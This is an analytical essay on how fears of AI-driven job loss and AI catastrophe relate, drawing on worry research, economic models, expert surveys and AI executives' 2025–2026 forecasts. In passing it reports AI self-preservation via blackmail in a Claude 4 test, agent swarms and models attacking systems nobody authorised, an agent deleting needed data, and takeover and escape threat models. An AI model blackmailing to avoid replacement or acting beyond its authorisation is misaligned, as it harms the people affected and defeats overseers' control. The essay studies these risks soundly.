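The psychologist Elke Weber's theory of a "finite pool of worry" predicts instead that more worry about one danger leaves less for others, because people have only so much emotional capacity for worry. Weber used it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and van Lange, 2023) describes the first experimental test, in which some farmers saw a forecast of a very dry spring and others saw information about past seasons. Those who saw the forecast worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty, but the experiment included only 14 farmers.

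The share of Americans who saw climate change as a very serious problem fell from 47 per cent in 2006 to 35 per cent in 2009, a period that included the 2008 financial crisis. A pressing worry about work and money may have pushed out a more distant worry about the planet, and fear of losing a job to AI could push out fear of an AI catastrophe in the same way. But Ekinci and van Lange point out that politicians also changed what they were saying about the climate in those years, which could explain the fall instead.

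The COVID-19 pandemic was a much better test, because a frightening new danger arrived suddenly while researchers were already tracking concern about the climate. The pandemic clearly drew attention away from climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) found in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020.

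Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that their concern about climate change had hardly changed. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought it was did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to people's own families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, during the pandemic, 55 per cent saw climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 per cent chose COVID-19. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the surveys and could have offset a fall in concern. The questions were also mostly about belief, so people might have worried less about the climate without changing their beliefs about it.

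The Norwegian study *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (2022) used data from 7,998 people and found that worry about climate change fell slightly between January 2020 and January 2021, especially among people born before 1980. If worry about the virus had displaced worry about the climate, the fall should have been largest among those most worried about infection, but there was no such correlation. Other worries during the pandemic, such as money or loneliness, might still have displaced some worry about the climate.

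The largest study, which Weber co-wrote, supports a finite pool of attention more than a finite pool of worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early poster of the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses and 17.6 million tweets. It reports that "worry begets worry", in that when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too.

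Comparing the same person's worries about the pandemic and climate change at different times rules out the possibility that the two are linked only because some people are more anxious than others. It doesn't rule out other causes, such as a bad month at home that raises both worries. Sisco and colleagues also checked whether the worries rose together because people saw the pandemic and climate change as related. This explained only part of the link, which leaves some room for affect generalisation, in which worry about one danger spreads to another.

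Ekinci and van Lange randomly assigned 402 British adults to read either a grim text about the pandemic or a history of doors. Those who read about the pandemic rated their anxiety at 47 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 in the other group. The researchers then asked participants how much of a possible £10 bonus they would give to an environmental charity. The amounts differed by about 5 pence between the groups, and their intentions to help the environment did not differ. A second experiment, with 400 people, found no effect on willingness to help refugees.

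These results are evidence against a large effect on action in either direction. But Ekinci and van Lange did not measure worry about the climate or refugees, so readers' worry could have risen or fallen without changing their generosity. People who felt personally closer to the pandemic did give more to the environmental charity, which fits affect generalisation. The researchers did not assign people to feel this way, though, so the link may exist because some people feel closer to crises in general.

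Some evidence does support Weber's theory. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of research on stress among young people, calls the evidence mixed. It cites findings that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts, and that pressing daily concerns may weaken climate anxiety among people struggling in other parts of their lives. An unemployed graduate who cannot pay the rent may likewise have less energy to worry about what AI might do in 2040 than someone with a secure job and a general unease about their career.

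Climate change and COVID-19 are also an imperfect parallel for AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people by 2020, whereas fear of an AI catastrophe is newer for most people and may be easier to displace. But climate change and a pandemic are largely separate problems, while both AI fears are about the same technology, so news about one can easily remind people of the other. There is a hint of this in the poster by Sisco and colleagues. When Twitter users gave more attention to COVID-19, they gave less to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was plainly damaging.

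With AI too, people could therefore pay less attention to a danger while worrying about it as much as before, or more. A translator who has lost her main client might be too busy looking for work to read about extinction, yet rate it as more frightening if a pollster asked. Someone absorbed in extinction warnings might stop following news about layoffs without feeling any calmer about their own job. The distraction claim is partly about attention, so evidence that one danger has crowded the other out of the news would not show that people fear the neglected danger less.

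## Do the two predictions follow from the same premises?

A person may fear both job loss and catastrophe simply because they find both predictions convincing. The usual arguments for the two predictions share the premise that AI will soon match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Each argument also needs two premises of its own.

| | Job loss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | AI will soon match or exceed people at most cognitive work | The same |
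| First added premise | Firms will adopt it quickly | It may pursue goals that nobody wanted, or people may misuse it |
| Second added premise | New work will not absorb the people it displaces | Safeguards will fail |

A person can consistently accept either argument and reject the other. An AI that always obeyed its owners could still do an accountant's work for less money, and an AI that sought power could be dangerous before it had replaced any accountants.

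### From capable AI to lost jobs

The case for fast adoption rests mainly on competition. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee. A company that kept its junior staff would lose out to a rival that replaced them. They expect most firms first to stop hiring beginners and later to lay people off, often during a recession, with the cuts moving up from the bottom to managers.

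Firms might even automate more than is good for them. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces its workers keeps the savings, but those workers then buy less from every firm. If ten equal firms share a market, each bears only about a tenth of the sales lost through its own layoffs. All ten may therefore automate, even though they would be better off if they all held back.

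The best-known objection comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan pointed out that factory owners gained little from swapping steam engines for electric generators. They took 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around electric power, and Narayanan expects offices to need decades to adapt to AI.

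Narayanan also argues that AI agents' capability has improved much faster than their reliability. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes how consistent a model is and how well it detects its own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An employer can use an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks much more easily than one that fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time.

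Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow adoption, but they expect competition to force it eventually. A new company built around AI also doesn't have to reorganise existing work. Slow adoption may not be much comfort to young people, since Narayanan expects work to be fundamentally reorganised in a couple of decades, when a student who is now 20 will be about 40.

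The second added premise, that new work will not absorb displaced workers, is open to the objection that it assumes there is a fixed amount of work to do, a mistake economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. Narayanan gives several examples of employment holding up despite automation. Cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, and the number of bank tellers grew. About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. Employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

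Average pay could rise too. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the share of American income going to labour fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. It estimates that more automation would lower this share further but raise average wages, because workers would get a smaller share of a larger total. According to the paper, inequality would also grow, and wages in some sectors could fall.

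The usual reply is that in all these examples the machine did part of the work and people did the rest. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they could turn to once machines do brain work as well. If AI can also do the new work, more demand for that work need not mean more jobs for people. People might still find jobs, but if AI does the same work equally well for $10,000 a year, few employers will pay a person much more than that. Drago and Laine cite the economic writer Matthew Barnett's point that people have to eat and AI does not, so competition could push wages below what a person needs to live.

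Evidence from today's labour market can't settle this. Some of these warnings draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Healthy employment among radiologists therefore fits both the optimistic and the pessimistic view. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the last stage of automation, when people have fewer tasks left, but AI may make them more productive at those tasks and the economy may be richer. Labour income depends on the product of these effects. If the number of tasks halves while the other two effects together double the value of each task, labour income stays the same.

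Economists mostly doubt that rapid AI progress would bring mass unemployment. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes a survey in which they forecast unemployment of 6 per cent in both 2030 and 2050 even if AI advances rapidly, compared with about 5 per cent in their general forecasts. They were much less sure how many people would be working or looking for work in 2050, with forecasts under rapid progress ranging from about 45 to 65 per cent. They disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not whether it would arrive. So an expert can accept something close to the shared premise without expecting a jobs collapse.

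### From capable AI to catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two ideas behind the standard argument that a very capable AI might do something nobody wanted. The orthogonality thesis is that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a more intelligent system will not automatically have better aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

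Many experts object that AI is a tool and has no goals of its own. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals or drives, and 35 per cent agreed that people could always just turn off a system that behaved badly. But 51 per cent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those who saw AI as a tool also tended to think people overstate the risk of catastrophe. These percentages are only a rough guide, since about nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not take part.

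The least worried experts in the survey were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. The arguments might persuade people who hear them, but worried people are also more likely to look for the arguments.

The tool objection doesn't rule out misuse, since an attacker would want an obedient tool. In the 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan answer a critic who rejects their conclusion about danger despite accepting much of their case on the economy. The critic thinks AI's economic effects look normal so far but expects it to become dangerous quickly in areas such as cyberattacks and biology.

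Kapoor and Narayanan think society can cope by becoming more resilient, without extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan adds that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks. If companies respect that limit, people will remain in charge where a failure would do the most harm.

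But companies may not respect it. Narayanan himself mentions firms that rushed to automate and then ran into legal liabilities, for example when an agent deleted data they needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms with strict human oversight will lose out to firms that hand more control to AI. Resilience also costs money, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Whether safeguards will fail therefore depends partly on institutions, and someone who has little trust in institutions may expect them to mishandle both unemployment and dangerous AI.

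Belief in slow adoption can also lower both fears. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan thinks fears of AI running amok are overblown for the same reason he doubts AI will transform work quickly. This reasoning makes sense for dangers that grow as companies use AI more widely, but less so for an AI escaping from the laboratory that built it, because that could happen before most companies adopt AI.

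Automation could make a catastrophe less likely. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI systems that can divert capacity from useful work to uses that risk a loss for everyone. If AI takes over more tasks while its total capacity stays the same, useful work becomes more rewarding, less capacity is left for harmful uses, and the risk falls. Wages may go up or down. Adding more AI capacity can cancel the benefit, so the result depends on what companies do next. Still, in this model, job loss and catastrophe need not become more likely together.

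### Who believes what

Hinton takes both dangers seriously. He was wrong about radiologists but still recommends plumbing as a career, and he warns that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. In the newsletter *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) traces both economic upheaval and a possible loss of control to AI that can build its own successor.

Others expect job loss but not catastrophe. The investor Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* treats unemployment and inequality as the real AI crisis and superintelligence as a distant prospect. Narayanan describes people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before AI makes their skills worthless and leaves them in a "permanent underclass". Their plan makes sense only if they expect money to keep its value, so they presumably do not expect extinction.

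Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, three of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, have described a sudden disaster of the kind Kasirzadeh calls "decisive". A superhuman AI gains computing power, uses it to gain more, and takes over vital infrastructure faster than people can respond. This could happen before AI had replaced many workers, so the three writers' argument doesn't depend on job loss, though they can accept that AI will take jobs.

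Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither mass unemployment nor catastrophe in the near future, although they think AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution. Narayanan makes an exception for a future break with past patterns, possibly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field.

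Because people can combine the beliefs in all these ways, neither prediction implies the other. But the shared premise can make the two fears rise together. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that if AI matches people at most cognitive work within ten years, there is a 50 per cent chance of mass unemployment and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. They also agree that otherwise neither will happen. Ana thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will get that far, and Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Ana should put the chance of mass unemployment at 40 per cent and of catastrophe at 8 per cent, while Ben should put them at 10 and 2 per cent.

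Ana is more worried about both job loss and catastrophe, but neither worry has caused the other. If she reads that the number of radiologists is growing, decides that new work will appear, and so halves her estimate of mass unemployment, her estimate of catastrophe should stay at 8 per cent. The surveys in Türkiye and the United States that measured both fears did not compare people with the same beliefs about AI progress, so those beliefs could explain some or all of the link they found. A layoff could still change Ana's estimate of catastrophe if she took it as evidence of what AI can do.

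There is some evidence that the shared premise matters for fear of catastrophe. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers were much less likely than other academics to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, and much less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The premise seems to matter less for economists' forecasts about jobs, since they expect little unemployment even if AI advances rapidly. But members of the public who have never heard of the lump-of-labour fallacy may go straight from "AI can do my job" to "I will lose my job".

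### How losing work could mean losing control

Some writers think mass job loss could itself lead to catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues call the process gradual disempowerment. Humanity as a whole could lose control even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why economies and governments serve people at all. They think voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but the main one is that these institutions cannot function without human work. Companies need staff and customers, and most customers get their money from wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the police and army on his side, because they could refuse orders or overthrow him.

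AI could remove these constraints one by one. Companies replace workers to keep up with competitors, so less money goes to wages and households have less to spend. Governments then collect less from workers and more from companies that own or use AI, so they have less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average wealthy country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that this process was under way.

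AI could also take over surveillance and parts of the police and army, so a government would no longer depend on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. By the time citizens noticed how little influence they had left, strikes would achieve nothing and protest might be impossible.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford to live. The worst case is extinction. Only the absolute form resembles what most people call a catastrophe, but the relative form would also be a permanent loss of control if people could never reverse it.

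Expecting job loss could speed this process up. If students and employers think AI will soon take over a skill, they have less reason to learn or teach it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

### Would governments really abandon their people?

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and more poverty than countries that depend on their people's work. This is the closest thing the argument has to historical evidence, and it is mixed. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource revenue per person, and each had had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. Oman spent heavily on public services, and child deaths there fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109.

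Some accounts overlook this difference. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens. It includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to believe given Oman's record.

Norway did better still, with an oil fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable, well-run democracy when it found oil, as few countries are. They attribute Oman's generosity partly to its rulers' fear of revolt, which surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove. But they also cite research in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. That gives established democracies some reason for hope, although a fully automated state would not need its citizens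 as workers, officials and soldiers, as Norway did.

A government might tax AI companies and give the money to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would leave people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. That dependence is a real weakness of the proposal, but it doesn't show that the payments would stop. Governments already support many pensioners who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. The argument therefore holds only if people also lose their influence as voters when their work loses its value.

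Governments may also continue to need people. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* that even AGI would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without humans. If they are right, officials would keep some power to delay or refuse orders, and the process could stop well before people lost all influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that these accounts portray people as too passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than either group. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to protect displaced workers.

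Free Systems predicts a serious backlash in the United States if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI, though it calls this threshold arbitrary. It estimates that a rise of that size could lower the vote share of the president's party by about two points, enough to have changed the result in 2024. Angry voters might then demand bans on AI in some industries and stop the boom altogether. In that case, early job losses could make a catastrophe less likely, because they would provoke resistance while people still had power.

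But resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also expect countries to fear falling behind rivals that automate faster. Much therefore depends on when voters react. They have far more leverage at 7 per cent unemployment than after AI has taken over most jobs and much of the police force.

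### Job loss as one cause among several

Kasirzadeh gives job loss a smaller role. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many lesser harms from AI could weaken society until one shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. A universal basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it. Fake videos, mass surveillance and insecure household devices have eroded trust and safety. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots spread and countries go to war.

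Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. It is also unclear how much the lost jobs matter to her scenario. A cyberattack could black out three continents even with full employment, though people who still had savings and trusted their governments might cope better.

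For anyone who finds these arguments convincing, fear of job loss gives a direct reason to fear catastrophe, mainly in its societal form. A designer who loses her job to AI while most people keep theirs has learned little about whether governments will stop needing citizens. Even losing half of all jobs might not be enough, since a state that still depended on the remaining workers for taxes and soldiers would have to keep them reasonably content. Fear of catastrophe could also increase fear of job loss, because someone who comes to believe in gradual disempowerment will see each round of layoffs as a loss of human power as well as income. But someone who fears a sudden takeover has no such reason to worry more about work, and if they expect it within a few years, they may think AI will have little time to take their job first.

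## What happens when the same executives predict job loss and catastrophe?

Most people never work through the arguments for either prediction. They hear the heads of AI companies say that AI will take jobs and might kill everyone, and they decide whether to believe the executives. A single speech can be a common cause of both fears without either fear affecting the other. One fear reinforces the other only if believing the speaker about jobs makes a listener more likely to believe them about catastrophe, or the reverse.

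### Dario Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly made both predictions and put numbers on them. In May 2025 he told Axios that within one to five years, half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear because of AI and unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent. He said companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" this. He thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people had no job.

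The interview was about work, but parts of the article could also have raised fear of catastrophe. Amodei said that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value, which is close to the argument for gradual disempowerment. Axios also reported that Anthropic's newest model, Claude 4, had threatened during a test to reveal an engineer's affair after learning that the engineer was going to replace it. A reader who came away more afraid of AI might have been reacting to the job forecast, the blackmail or both.

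Some of Amodei's staff made firmer predictions about job loss. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, thought a drop in white-collar employment was very likely within two years and almost certain within five, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans* (2025). Douglas expected this even if AI progress stalled, because he thought existing methods could automate office work given enough of the right data. His forecast is therefore a reason to worry about office jobs, but it doesn't imply that superhuman AI is close.

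At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei repeated his warning about jobs and gave his best-known figure for catastrophe, a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". That phrase could cover extinction, dictatorship or something milder. Windows Central's headline, *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job losses*, presented the 25 per cent as the chance of job losses. Wording like this can link the two dangers in readers' minds even when the speaker has kept them separate.

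In January 2026, Amodei connected the two predictions himself in an essay. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works for days or weeks without supervision, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, lists the dangers Amodei sees in such a system: biological weapons, loss of control, widespread job losses and concentrated wealth. Amodei also repeated his forecast about entry-level jobs, so both predictions rest on the arrival of the same kind of system.

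The essay is more guarded than some of the coverage. Amodei wrote that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off, while Kahn reported a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years. People who hear only the firmer version may later blame Amodei for a wrong forecast, even though he had hedged it.

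Amodei sounded more hopeful about work in May 2026, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper legal work might similarly attract so many new clients that lawyers stay busy. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent can expand to fill people's time and make them ten times as productive. But employment would hold up only if customers bought about ten times as much of what those people produce.

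He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause major disruption. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei either changed his mind because of new evidence or found the earlier warnings too damaging while Anthropic was dealing with a Pentagon lawsuit and uncertain regulation.

In June, however, Amodei said that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Within about a year, he had predicted mass unemployment, suggested that new demand might prevent it, and gone back to warning that it could be permanent.

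### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings that drew the most attention in 2026 were about catastrophe, and they began with Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In seven posts on X, Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary.

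Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman and able to "revolutionize any field overnight". He did not mention jobs, but a young accountant could easily read the claim as a forecast about accountancy.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation statement by Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher. One person can account for several views, so the audience was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

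Many of Coxon's peers agreed with him in public, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their replies. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than ten per cent. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that there was not yet a viable scientific plan for AI that improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

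On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI had disclosed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

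He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He did not propose halting AI development. The essay lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but neither of his reasons for slowing down involves jobs.

That weekend Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

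### Executives who disagree

Altman had become less worried about jobs by then. A year earlier he had warned that many jobs would disappear completely. *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that in May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that the large white-collar job losses he had expected had not happened and that his instincts about AI's economic effects had been wrong. Claims Journal headlined its article *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026).

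Altman's own experience may have contributed to his admission that he overestimated AI's threat to jobs. He let an AI answer his emails and work messages, then went back to writing them himself because he found that people cared about dealing with a human. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes this experience in *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026).

Altman played down job losses in May and called for slower AI development in September. These positions are compatible, since a customer's preference for human contact could protect a salesman's job but wouldn't stop an AI from hacking a power station. By October he was again saying that AI would upend jobs, though he thought young people could benefit by starting businesses, as Fore reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (2026).

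Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the forecast of mass job loss, and told start-up founders in mid-2026 that the story of AI destroying jobs was completely backwards. He distinguishes the purpose of a job from the tasks that serve it. AI may read scans or write code, he argues, but people still have to communicate, make judgements and take responsibility. He said the number of software engineering jobs had grown by about 10 per cent in a year and radiology jobs by about 20 per cent over several years, because hospitals and companies had long backlogs of work. He accepts that some occupations will disappear.

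As 凤凰网 points out, Huang's argument works only if employers use what they save to do more business. If demand is fixed, or managers prefer to cut costs, jobs will still disappear. Even if his argument persuades someone about jobs, it doesn't show whether people can keep control of AI.

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a pause in developing more powerful AI. He now says work will become optional, like a hobby, so he expects something like the end of jobs but does not present it as a disaster. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, by contrast, dismisses the prediction of catastrophe.

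A student who follows the news could find a prominent person to support any combination of the two predictions. She may decide whom to believe based on who has been right before.

### The job forecast as a test of the speaker

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs has a deadline of May 2030, but his forecast of a 25 per cent chance of disaster has no deadline. A safe outcome would not refute the disaster forecast either, because he also gave a 75 per cent chance that things would not go really badly. Listeners may therefore use the jobs forecast to decide how seriously to take the disaster forecast.

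Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Amodei is a good judge of AI. She gives his job forecast a 60 per cent chance of coming true by 2030 if he is a good judge and 20 per cent if he isn't. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent if he is and 5 per cent if he isn't, which makes 15 per cent overall. She also thinks that if mass unemployment is coming by 2030, there is a 25 per cent chance that it will be visible by late 2026. The table shows how her views should change if news about jobs affects her view of catastrophe only by changing her trust in Amodei.

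| What Maya learns | Chance that Amodei is a good judge | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 15% |
| No mass unemployment by late 2026 | 47% | 14% |
| No mass unemployment by May 2030 | 33% | 12% |
| Mass unemployment by May 2030 | 75% | 20% |

If mass unemployment arrives, Maya becomes more afraid of catastrophe. The effect is fairly small, even though she relies heavily on Amodei's judgement. It could also work in reverse, if a frightening incident with an AI agent made her trust him more and therefore take his job forecast more seriously.

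So far, Anthropic's own data offer little support for the job forecast. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, Lichtenberg reports. The rate was 4.2 per cent in June. Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory noted that no occupation on the US Labor Department's list consisted entirely of tasks Claude could do, and that people still had to direct AI and catch its errors.

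McCrory did find that hiring of young workers had slowed in the occupations most exposed to AI, which is where Amodei expected the losses to begin. Other labour data are also mixed. 华尔街见闻 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, but it also cites a study of nearly 22,000 American companies which found that those spending most on AI increased their staff by 10.2 per cent.

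A better test will come in mid-2027. McCrory does not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment by then, while Douglas thought a drop in white-collar employment was "very likely" within two years, a period that ends in June 2027. Both could be right if office workers who lose their jobs find other work, but a sharp rise in unemployment among office workers would count against McCrory.

The job forecast could fail because companies adopt AI slowly, even if the executives are right about what AI can do. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. Kahn reports that this proved largely true at Anthropic, but that the share in most other businesses was about 20 to 40 per cent. Amodei seems to have judged correctly what AI could do but overestimated how quickly other companies would use it.

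Slow job losses are weak evidence against a catastrophe in which an AI escapes from its developer, because that could happen before most employers had adopted the AI. They are better evidence against gradual disempowerment, which depends on widespread use.

Many listeners will not make this distinction and will conclude that Amodei exaggerates. 华尔街见闻 asked in July whether the panic about jobs had been a case of crying wolf. If people decide it was, they may also ignore a warning about catastrophe that deserves attention.

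Amodei could reply that warnings are meant to change what happens. In June 2026 he explained that he had spoken out about jobs to help policymakers prepare, not to be a prophet of doom. He makes a similar point about catastrophe in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the danger depends on people's choices and is not like a roll of dice with fixed odds. If no catastrophe happens, he can credit the precautions. But this defence does not explain why unemployment has stayed low so far, because in June he was still asking for the wage insurance and basic income meant to cushion job losses.

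Some of the warnings about control are also easier to check than a forecast of extinction. By September 2027 people should have a better idea of whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. People could learn from this, without waiting for unemployment figures, that AI systems sometimes do dangerous things their developers did not intend.

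### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think neither prediction deserves much trust because both help to sell AI. In May 2025, CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* pointed out that Amodei cited no research for his claim about half of entry-level jobs and made it days after his company released a new model. The article compared him to the head of a soda company who announces that soda-making technology will ruin the world economy.

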